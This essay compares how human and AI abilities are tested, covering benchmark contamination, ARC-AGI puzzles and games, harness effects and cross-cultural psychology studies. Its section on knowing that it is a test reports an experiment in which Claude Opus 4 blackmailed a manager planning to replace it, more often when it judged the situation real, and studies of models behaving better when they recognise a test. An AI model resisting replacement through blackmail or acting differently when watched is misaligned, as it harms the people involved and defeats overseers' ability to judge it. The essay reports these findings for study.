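A model may benefit from having seen a question even if it can't recite it, so a more direct check is to write a parallel set of new questions and see whether the score falls. SciEval, a science benchmark, has some fixed physics questions and others that a program generates anew. GPT-4 answered 65% of the fixed questions correctly but only 26% of the generated ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the generated questions could also be harder. A fair comparison needs two sets of equal difficulty, and the simplest way to check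 this is to give both to people who have seen neither.

More recent models do well on questions that could not have leaked. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, point out that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's model Claude. Such a proof could not have been in Claude's training data, because mathematicians had sought one since 1859 without success.

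Memorised answers can't explain results like these, but other kinds of familiarity may still have helped. Olympiad problems have a recognisable style, and a model can practise on past problems, as human contestants do. Fodor cites an estimate that practice with the form of the questions, rather than the questions themselves, added about 20 percentage points to GPT-3 models' scores on older benchmarks.

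### An alphabet in the wrong order

A model may get a new question right by combining the answers to similar old ones. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval". To detect it, researchers change a problem in a way that should make little difference to anyone who understands it. If the change contradicts something everyone knows, such as the order of the alphabet, they call the new problem *counterfactual*.

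The best-known dispute over such problems began in 2023, when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu published *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 four sets of analogy problems, and it beat human volunteers on most of them. One set used Raven-style matrices with digits in place of shapes. They wrote these problems themselves, so GPT-3 had not seen the exact items. Another set used letter strings. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to? The natural answer is *pqrt*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

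Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell doubted that this skill was general. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how they gave people and several GPT models the same kind of problem with a made-up alphabet. Suppose the alphabet begins x, b, m, a, k. If *xbm* changes to *xba*, then *bma* should change to *bmk*. Other versions replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as on the original problems, but the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell usually found the same pattern when they altered the digit matrices and a set of analogies between stories.

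Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that the altered problems also tested counting. To solve them, a model has to keep track of each letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet, and the language models of the time were bad at counting. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run small programs that could count for it, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. Lewis and Mitchell had tried to rule out this explanation by asking the models for the next letter in the new alphabet, which the models usually got right. But finding the next letter is easier than tracking several positions while looking for a rule, so their check doesn't rule it out.

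Both sides seem to have been partly right. If GPT-4 could identify the analogy but could not count, its low score underestimated its reasoning, just as a pencil-and-paper test would have underestimated the Zambian children who copied patterns well in wire. But people coped with the new alphabet without writing programs, so GPT-4's skill did depend more on familiar material than theirs.

In 2025 Mitchell's group tested models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, on ConceptARC, a simpler version of Chollet's grid puzzles. Each puzzle depends on one basic idea, such as inside and outside. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the other cases, the models gave a wrong rule, or one that fitted the examples but missed the idea. In a puzzle about horizontal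 and vertical shapes, Google's Gemini looked for a pattern in the digits that stood for the colours, which a person looking at a coloured picture could not have done.

Fox and Mitchum also learned more from the rules people followed than from how many answers they got right. Mitchell's result suggests that accuracy alone made the models of 2025 look somewhat better at abstract reasoning than they were. But the models gave the intended rule for most of the puzzles they solved, so the result does not show that they were only retrieving answers.

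### The same practice for everyone

To find out how much practice with a type of task matters, researchers can give every test-taker the same amount. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt did this with language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They defined "training on the test task" as using knowledge of the tests to decide how to train a model. Developers can do this without cheating, for example by adding more arithmetic problems to the training data because they know that customers compare arithmetic scores.

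One study compared dozens of openly available models, allowing for how much computing had gone into training each one. The newer models did better than the older ones on exam-style questions and school arithmetic. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions and tested them all again, and most of the newer models' advantage disappeared.

Psychologists would need to run a similar experiment to find out how much of a gap on Raven's matrices comes from unfamiliarity. It is easier with models because a researcher can train a copy and keep the original for comparison. The result suggests that much of those models' apparent progress came from practice. But the experiment covers only open models from 2024 or earlier, and later models may have abilities that an older model could not gain from a few practice questions.

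A model that has learned arithmetic from practice questions can do arithmetic, but the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Fodor describes a study in which training on practice questions for reading and question-answering tests doubled the models' scores on those tests, while training for some benchmarks lowered scores on others. Similarly, coaching raises people's scores on parts of an IQ test, but the coached scores predict their performance on other tasks less well.

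### Keeping the puzzles secret

Chollet's grid puzzles are a good case because he and his colleagues tried hard to prevent memorisation and have since published evidence that their precautions were not enough. They now call the original test ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The test-taker gets two attempts at each new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so knowing the answer to one should not reveal the answer to another. According to Mitchell, Chollet published 800 of his 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 secret.

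For several years the test was very hard for machines. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In a statement that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet said that language models' scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

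OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, as the rules allowed. Those puzzles had been online since 2019, so earlier models had probably been trained on some of them too, without much benefit. Unlike those models, o3 worked through a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Training on the public puzzles may have helped it reason about grids, but is unlikely to explain its performance by itself.

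In March 2025 Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. An average puzzle takes people about five minutes, compared with half a minute for ARC-AGI-1. The test has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles. The organisers use a "semi-private" set to test commercial models, which involves sending puzzles over the internet and so carries some risk of a leak. They keep the fully private set for a competition. The best competition entry scored 24% in 2025. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

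Part of this ability needs no earlier practice. In 2025 Isaac Liao and Albert Gu built CompressARC, a neural network with 76,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a typical language model. It starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It searches for the shortest description of the examples and uses that to fill in the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, though the designers' choices about how to describe a grid must have helped.

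### The colour code

Language models usually receive the grids as arrays of digits, with 0 for black, 3 for green, 6 for magenta and so on. In late 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop had set up to run the tests, checked the performance of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt did not mention ARC or list the colours the digits stood for. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", and both colours are correct.

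If Gemini had picked two different colours at random from the ten in the code, it would have had one chance in 90 of getting both right. The digits also gave no obvious sign that they stood for colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model must have learned a good deal from ARC data, since it recognised the code from the layout of the numbers alone.

This is solid evidence that Gemini was familiar with the format, but weaker evidence about its score. Gemini could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles without having seen a secret one. Chollet and colleagues think that familiarity helped models to solve the puzzles but can't say by how much. Testers could get some idea by replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols. This wouldn't change a puzzle's rule, so a large fall in the score would suggest that recognising the code had helped.

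They were more worried about what this meant for secret tests. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes how a developer could prepare a model for secret puzzles without seeing any of them:

1. Ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers with a program.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat, if necessary for millions of puzzles.

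If the secret puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, the puzzles invented for training will cover most of the ideas in both, leaving the model little to work out during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, although it does not know whether developers did it on purpose. Keeping the test puzzles secret still stops a model from memorising their answers, but no longer stops it from practising on similar puzzles beforehand.

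The Foundation's explanation is plausible, but the colour code alone can't confirm it. Direct evidence would have to come from the companies' training records.

### Games without instructions

The Foundation responded by releasing ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of 135 small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a container and another pours paint from it, then work out how to use them to copy a pattern.

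Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are split into a semi-private set and a fully private set of 55 each. The Foundation deliberately made these 110 games harder than the public ones and different in kind. It also tried to make the games different from one another. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go".

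The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level of a game,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a typical number for people who finished the level on their first try. (The Foundation caps h / a at 1.15.) A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level. The testers stop it after five times as many, so any level it finishes is worth at least 4%. Later levels count for more.

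In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, which means the models finished hardly any levels beyond the easy opening ones. People had solved every game without instructions.

Familiarity seems to have made the next models do worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often mistook a new game for a famous one such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. The habit of reading from right to left can similarly mislead someone solving a matrix puzzle.

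Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows selected results from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
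| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores above 97% come from runs in which extra software let the model carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Without that software, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is the score to compare with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. It is still a very large improvement in two months.

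ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the extra software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even after they learned to win. They accepted that Astra had passed human level by their own measure.

High scores on the grid puzzles do not guarantee success at the games. Inkling 2 Small solved 96.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but made almost no progress on the games in ARC-AGI-3. We would expect this if its developer, Thinking Machines, had trained it on many grid puzzles and few games. But the games also require exploration and long plans, which a small model might do poorly at however much it was trained.

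### Fast learning or long practice

Astra's score can't come from memorised answers. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves, but it would be useless on the semi-private games that Astra played. Those games may conceivably have leaked, since companies' computers receive them during testing. But the 2026 competition used the fully private set, and Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system that can run offline.

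Recordings of Astra's play also suggest that it was working out the rules as it went. In one run, it had tools for writing and running code while it played a maze-like game with guards and patrols. It first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. If it had already known the game, it would have had little reason to build its programs in stages.

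Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The Foundation had shown three of its games to the public in July 2025, so developers had plenty of time to invent others like them. A forum post quotes Chollet as predicting in February 2026 that scores would "go up fast" if the big companies targeted the test as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. The scores did go up fast, but they would also have done so if the models had become better at reasoning in general.

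Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. The best independent evidence on whether familiarity helped comes from Guanghan Ning, who tested the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 beat the older Opus 4.8 on Witness, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common rules before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games, though his test could not show what data Anthropic had trained on.

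Greg Kamradt, one of the makers of ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being much worse overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, though smaller ones. Kamradt is right that a single game proves little, but the difference between the two improvements is what we would expect if part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice. Another possible explanation is that Witness is less sensitive to whatever improved in Opus 5.

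The number of actions does not settle the question either. ARC Prize treats it as a measure of how much experience a player needs in order to learn a game, but it counts only experience in that particular game. Someone who has played a thousand similar games will also need fewer moves in the next one. When Opus 5 stated the rules of a Witness puzzle before moving, it had presumably recognised them, yet a count of its moves would have made this look like very fast learning. (The people in the comparison group had played other games too, so the same doubt applies to their scores.)

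The claim that machine scores mostly reflect familiarity is therefore wrong if it means that the best models have seen the answers. Practice may still partly explain the scores, but it explains less the further the secret games are from anything a model has practised. Earlier models had read about many video games, and this often misled them. If practice on invented games raised later models' scores from below 1% to nearly 100% on games with different rules, it must have taught them something fairly general, at least about games of this sort.

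Kamradt thought that judging how broad the gains were would require detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks. Testers could order new games by how far their rules depart from those of existing ones. If a model's advantage over its predecessor shrinks steadily as the games get stranger, practice is the likelier explanation for the advantage. Testers could also write pairs of games that need the same reasoning, one following the usual conventions and one breaking them, for example by making objects fall sideways. Malda and colleagues did much the same with swimming pools and three-legged pots. Testers would also need people's scores on both games to check that the strange version was not simply harder.

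The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Models whose training ended before its format became public could not have practised for it on purpose, so their scores would be better evidence of general ability than those of models released six months later. A later model could also be better for other reasons, however.

An experiment would be more convincing, and open models now make one possible. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents try short sequences of moves, record confirmed rules and rejected ideas, and save useful programs for later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games. However, one of the two final entries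 used a version with extra training, and the whole system was built for these tests.

Researchers could train one copy of such a model on a million invented games and another on the same amount of unrelated material. They could then test both on ARC-AGI-3, on Witness and on tasks that are not games, such as finding the fault in an unfamiliar machine. If the first copy did better only on ARC-AGI-3, its practice would have taught it little beyond that test. If it also did better at finding the fault, the practice would have improved an ability that people use outside games.

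## How the testing situation changes a score

Practice can change a test-taker's ability. A tester can also raise or lower a score without changing that ability, by rewording a question, replacing the equipment or letting the test-taker keep notes. Psychologists therefore distinguish *competence*, which is having an ability, from *performance*, which is showing it under particular conditions. A score records performance, and the tester has to infer competence from it.

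The inference can go wrong in either direction, and Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an example of each. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. He concluded that they do not know the toy still exists. Many later psychologists think babies know this at a much younger age, but fail his test because they forget about the toy or cannot yet coordinate the movements needed to uncover it.

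Clever Hans, a German horse, showed the opposite error. In 1904 he appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry decided that his abilities were real. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found that Hans succeeded only when he could see the face of a questioner who knew the answer. The horse was watching for small changes of expression and stopped tapping when he saw them.

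After a low score, a tester should look for other conditions in which the test-taker succeeds. A few clear successes can show the ability, as long as the new conditions don't give away the answer. After a high score, the tester should remove anything that might have helped and check whether the score stays high.

### How a fool would sort

The best-known human example of a hidden ability comes from the Kpelle of Liberia. In the 1960s, Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and their colleagues asked Kpelle adults to sort 20 objects into groups. The researchers expected four groups of five: foods, tools, food containers and clothing. The adults instead paired things that people use together, such as a potato and the knife that cuts it, and often explained that a wise man could only do it this way. When the exasperated researchers asked, "How would a fool do it?", the adults produced the four groups of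 five.

Greenfield (1997), in *You Can't Take It With You*, traces the wise man and the fool to a 1968 paper by Glick, and the potato and the knife to a 1971 book by the team. Glick's account, as Greenfield quotes it, doesn't give the number of people who heard the question or changed their sorting. The story also changed as people retold it. Shields (2008), in *How Would a Fool Do It?*, quotes a 2007 New Yorker article in which Malcolm Gladwell called the task a version of the Similarities test from Wechsler's intelligence scale for children. The Kpelle were sorting objects, not answering questions about pairs of words, so Gladwell's version makes the story sound more like a finding about IQ than it was.

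If Glick's account is accurate, it is still good evidence that the Kpelle participants could sort by category. The question about the fool prompted them to try something else but gave no hint of what, and they were very unlikely to arrive at four correct groups of five by luck. Greenfield concludes that the answer the researchers considered intelligent seemed foolish to the participants. It is less clear whether the Kpelle would have used categories unprompted on a problem where categories help.

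The same team studied that question with memory experiments, described in *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971). They read people a list of 20 familiar things that fell into categories and asked them to recall as many as they could. Kpelle children and adults recalled about seven on the first attempt and only about nine on the fifth. Unlike older American schoolchildren, they did not group the items by category.

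To test whether people were simply not trying, the researchers offered some adults up to 25 cents for good recall, on top of a flat 35 cents, when 75 cents was a good day's wage. The bonus made no difference. In a second experiment, they added a pebble to a pile for each correct word, to stand for money, and several people called out more words, including wrong ones. But people remembered many more items, and grouped them by category far more often, when the researchers had them sort the items into cups. Scribner (1974) notes that other ways of signalling the categories had a similar effect on West African adults who could not read.

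These results are much better documented than the story of the fool, and support a more limited conclusion. People who seemed unable to organise a list by category could do so when something reminded them of the categories. Kpelle high-school students did it without a reminder. Whether that counts as a difference in ability depends on whether the tester wants to measure people's ability to use a strategy or their tendency to think of it themselves.

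### A strange machine and two matchboxes

Cole's team also gave the Kpelle an American test of inference, using a borrowed machine with three panels. Pressing a button on the left panel produced a marble, and pressing one on the right panel produced a ball bearing. Dropping one of these, say the marble, into a hole in the middle panel released a small metal charm. People learned each step separately. The team then opened all three panels at once to see whether people would get the marble and put it straight into the hole.

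Only 15% of unschooled Kpelle aged 17 to 19 solved the reasoning problem on the machine, compared with 30% of students of the same age. About half of American eight- and nine-year-olds had solved it. But many of the Kpelle looked frightened of the machine, and others sat quietly waiting for further questions. Cole and his colleagues called the study a model of how not to do a cross-cultural experiment, because they could not tell whether fear, unclear instructions or poor reasoning had caused the low scores.

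They then built a version with the same logic. Two matchboxes held keys of different colours, and one key opened a locked box with a sweet inside. This time, 80% of adults who could not read took the right key and opened the box directly.

The new version might have required less inference, because everyone in the area knew that keys open locks. To check this, the researchers mixed parts of the two versions in seven combinations and tested each on a separate group of 20 Kpelle schoolchildren. Starting with matchboxes made the problem easier, while ending with a lock and key made the children faster but had little other effect. American first-graders also did better when they started with matchboxes. Cole and colleagues concluded that neither group had any special difficulty combining the steps, as long as the materials were not strange or frightening.

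This is strong evidence that testing with the machine had hidden an ability. A researcher who used only the machine could have found a large, repeatable difference between Americans and Kpelle and wrongly published it as a difference in reasoning.

### Premises that people could not vouch for

Sometimes people do badly on a test because they understand the question differently from the tester. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed farmers in Central Asia, many of whom could not read. He told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Some replied that they had never been there and that he should ask someone who had.

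Sylvia Scribner met the same response among the Kpelle in the 1970s. She told one man that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, and asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. He answered that he could not say because he did not know Mr Smith, and that if he knew a man he could answer questions about him. Scribner pointed out that he was reasoning soundly from a premise of his own. When people reasoned from her premises, they nearly always got the answer right.

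Luria's interviews are vivid but hard to evaluate. He conducted them while the Soviet government was forcing farmers into collectives, which gave people a good reason not to vouch for things they had not seen, and he didn't publish them in full until some forty years later. Scribner's records are better, and an experiment supports her reading of them. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that Brazilian adults with little schooling reasoned more often from unfamiliar premises if the experimenter said the premises were about another planet. This removed any suggestion that the adults were supposed to know the facts. Schooling may still make a difference, since pupils get years of practice at answering questions about people and places they know nothing about.

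A single phrase can have as large an effect. In Senegal in the 1960s, Greenfield poured water from a short, wide beaker into a tall, thin one and asked Wolof children who had not been to school whether the amount was still the same. The children were silent when she then asked, "Why do you think it is the same?", and asking "Why do you say it is the same?" did not help. When she asked, "Why is the water the same?", they gave reasons as articulate as those of Piaget's pupils in Geneva. Greenfield thinks the children did not separate their thoughts about the water from the water itself, but they may just have found it odd for an adult to ask about their thoughts. Either way, if she had used an exact translation of the Swiss procedure, she would have concluded that they could not explain their answers.

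Testers can also mistake boredom for inability. *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing* retells a nineteenth-century traveller's report that people on Vancouver Island seemed mentally "asleep" and quickly tired of questions that took thought. Franz Boas, who knew the same people, replied that the traveller had asked trifling questions in a foreign language. When a conversation interested them, Boas often tired before they did.

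### An animated fox

If instructions can hide an ability, testers might try giving them without language. Most non-verbal tests still begin with an adult explaining the task aloud, which puts a child who barely knows the language at a disadvantage. In *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)*, Kijamet, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a tablet test that replaces these explanations with short animations. They gave it to 703 children aged about nine in Luxembourg, where most pupils speak neither Luxembourgish nor German at home.

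In each animation, a fox demonstrates the task by pointing, smiling and mumbling. It deliberately chooses a wrong answer, and a red frowning face appears. Then it chooses the right one, and a green smiling face appears. The children must solve some practice puzzles before they can begin the real ones. There is no time limit, partly because some cultures value precision above speed. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Thinking and Intelligence* cites experiments in which the size of a cultural difference in sorting depended on whether the researchers timed the task. The testers did use some speech, introducing the session and the tablets in Luxembourgish.

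The results were encouraging. FLUX scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on a short version of Raven's matrices, but at only 0.22 with scores on a German listening test. Of the 132 questions, 13 favoured one group or another without a matching question to balance them. Three of these favoured children who spoke Luxembourgish or German at home, and three favoured the other children.

But no group of children took FLUX with spoken instructions, so the study can't show that the fox made the test fairer. Checks on single questions could also miss a misunderstanding that affected a whole set of puzzles, as they could with the Dutch fairy-tale names. The direct evidence that animation helps comes from two earlier studies that Kijamet and colleagues cite. In one, seven- and eight-year-olds scored higher on puzzles about shapes when animation was added to simple spoken instructions. In the other,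 six- and seven-year-olds understood mathematical tasks better from animations on a tablet than from speech. Researchers could test whether FLUX is fairer by giving spoken instructions to a random half of the children and seeing whether scores fell more among those who spoke other languages at home. The cartoon fox also relies on conventions that some children may not know, and Kijamet and colleagues accept that the test might work less well in places where children rarely take tests of this kind.

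### One model under two harnesses

AI testing has a case similar to the strange machine and the matchboxes. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, was 62.7% under one harness, but it scored 99.9% under another. Both harnesses gave the model all the information it needed about the state of the game, but they differed in what it could remember.

Before each move, Astra produces a long chain of reasoning. Under the Standard harness, it loses this reasoning after the move and keeps only whatever notes it wrote. These could be very short, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets too long.

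ARC Prize ran Astra under both harnesses at six settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, so the fairest comparisons are along the rows. The harness made a difference of 36 percentage points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low setting. Extra reasoning helped a great deal under the Standard harness, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning, but hardly at all under the other, which kept it. Oddly, the model did better under the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Keeping the reasoning also made the run cheaper at the low setting, at about $21,000 compared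 with $38,000 under the Standard harness.

Someone who had seen only the 17.5% would have thought that Astra could barely play these games. Cole and his colleagues would have made a similar mistake if they had used only the machine. Their evidence was weaker in one respect. A person who has solved the problem once is no longer new to it, so they had to give the two versions to different people, whereas ARC Prize could start the same model afresh each time.

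ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare through the same simple interface, and ARC Prize thinks a machine with fully general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it.

However, identical conditions can suit some test-takers better than others. Zambian and English children who copied patterns with a pencil also worked under identical conditions. If OpenAI trained Astra to rely on its earlier reasoning, the Standard harness removes something that another model might not need.

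The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human scores came from about 500 members of the public, who did not forget their thoughts after every move. A person who did would probably play badly too, and we would blame the forgetting. The software also gave Astra no hints about the games, so it did not help the way Clever Hans's questioners did. Someone could object that deciding what to write down is part of intelligence, so the 62.7% measures something the higher score leaves out. Even so, the 62.7% reflects playing and note-taking together. A company that wants to use Astra should look at the score from the harness closer to its own software.

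ARC Prize does not compare people's scores with those from runs in which Astra could write its own programs, because the people had neither programming tools nor a scratch pad.

### The wording of the question and the form of the answer

Smaller changes to a test can also affect the score. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can test its grammar without asking it anything, by checking whether it gives "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". In a 2024 study that Mitchell describes, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that several fairly small models did well on this test but badly when asked outright whether sentences were grammatical. The models had learned the grammar, but answering a question about it was an additional task.

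Mitchell's group found something similar in 2025, when it gave o3, Claude and Gemini simple grid puzzles as pictures instead of digits. The models did poorly, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then got the size of the grid wrong. A tester who marked only the finished grids would have underestimated the models' reasoning with pictures and overestimated it with digits.

The wording of a prompt has less predictable effects. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues (2025) repeatedly put difficult science questions to two OpenAI models. Asking politely raised the models' accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, and restricting the form of the answer also helped in some cases and hurt in others. A tester therefore can't rely on finding one best wording, and it is safer to use several and report how much the score varies. Newer models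 may be steadier than the old ones in these studies, but the Astra results show that conditions could still make an enormous difference in late 2026.

### Knowing that it is a test

Cole and his colleagues noticed that American schoolchildren often asked whether an experiment was an intelligence test and became anxious to do well. Kpelle villagers were more likely to wonder whether the visitor was a tax collector. People who recognise a test may try harder. On a questionnaire, they may also describe themselves too favourably, which psychologists call *social desirability bias*. A job applicant, for example, has an obvious reason to agree with the statement "I am always on time".

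*Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (Salecha et al., 2024) tested for this bias by varying how many questions from a standard personality questionnaire a model saw at once. Twenty questions together are easier to recognize as a personality test than one is. As the number grew, the models described themselves more favorably, for example as more outgoing and less anxious. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 standard deviations on the human scale, a very large effect. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the shift but did not eliminate it, so a habit of agreeing could not fully explain it. However, a model that answers twenty questions together also has access to its earlier answers, and may be keeping later ones consistent with them.

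Later studies tested recognition more directly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test material from records of real use. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test material as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human volunteers.

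Recognising a test is also associated with different behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4 worked for an invented company and discovered that a manager planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed him in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Believing it was being tested may have made the model behave better, but the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so something else in its reasoning could have affected both the conclusion and the choice to blackmail.

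A model's favourable answers can have different causes from a person's. A job applicant who claims to be punctual usually knows how often he is late and wants the job, whereas a model may have no such private knowledge and nothing to gain. It learned from text in which people filling in questionnaires tend to describe themselves well, and its developers then trained it to sound like a helpful assistant. Either stage of training could produce flattering answers without any wish to impress.

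Testers try to get franker answers from people by making a questionnaire anonymous or disguising its purpose. The equivalent for a model might be to ask each question in a separate conversation, so that no conversation contains the whole questionnaire. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) did this with 300 questions about how AI models behave, such as how readily they refuse requests. Contreras also had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was only 0.09.

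Flattery alone can't explain the low correlation. If every model had exaggerated its good points by the same amount, the most cautious model would still have described itself as the most cautious, and the correlation would have stayed high. Either the models exaggerated by very different amounts or their answers had little to do with their behaviour. For caution, the trait on which the human raters were most consistent, the correlation was slightly negative. Talkativeness was a partial exception, at 0.40. Contreras suggests that training shapes how models describe themselves without making the description match what they do. If he is right, hiding the test from a model may remove the flattery without producing an accurate answer.

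Testers can, however, alter a model's internal activity during a test, which they could never do to a job applicant. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them while the model worked through test scenarios. In some scenarios the model then behaved somewhat worse. This is more direct evidence than the blackmail experiment that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour, although suppressing those patterns may also have disturbed other things.

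## Disputes over what a capability test measures

Even when the instructions are clear and the software works well, a score shows only how someone did on particular items, which may not reflect the ability the test is named for. A test called "reasoning" may partly measure reading, and people who agree about every score may still disagree about whether the scores measure intelligence.

Psychologists discuss this problem under the name *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of a particular construct. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. An easy way to avoid the problem is to accept the psychologist Edwin Boring's claim that "measurable intelligence is simply what the tests of intelligence test" (quoted in Fradera, 2018). No intelligence test could then measure the wrong thing, but we could infer nothing from a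 high score beyond performance on the test.

### Reliable but misnamed

Suppose a teacher gives a weekly spelling test by dictating words in a quiet voice. A slightly deaf child who spells well gets a low mark every time, because the marks partly measure hearing.

Suppose spelling ability accounts for 60% of the variation in the class's marks, hearing for 30% and luck for 10%. The test then has a reliability of 0.9, which most testers would be happy with, yet a third of the reliable variation comes from hearing. Repeating the test will not reveal this, because the children's hearing stays the same.

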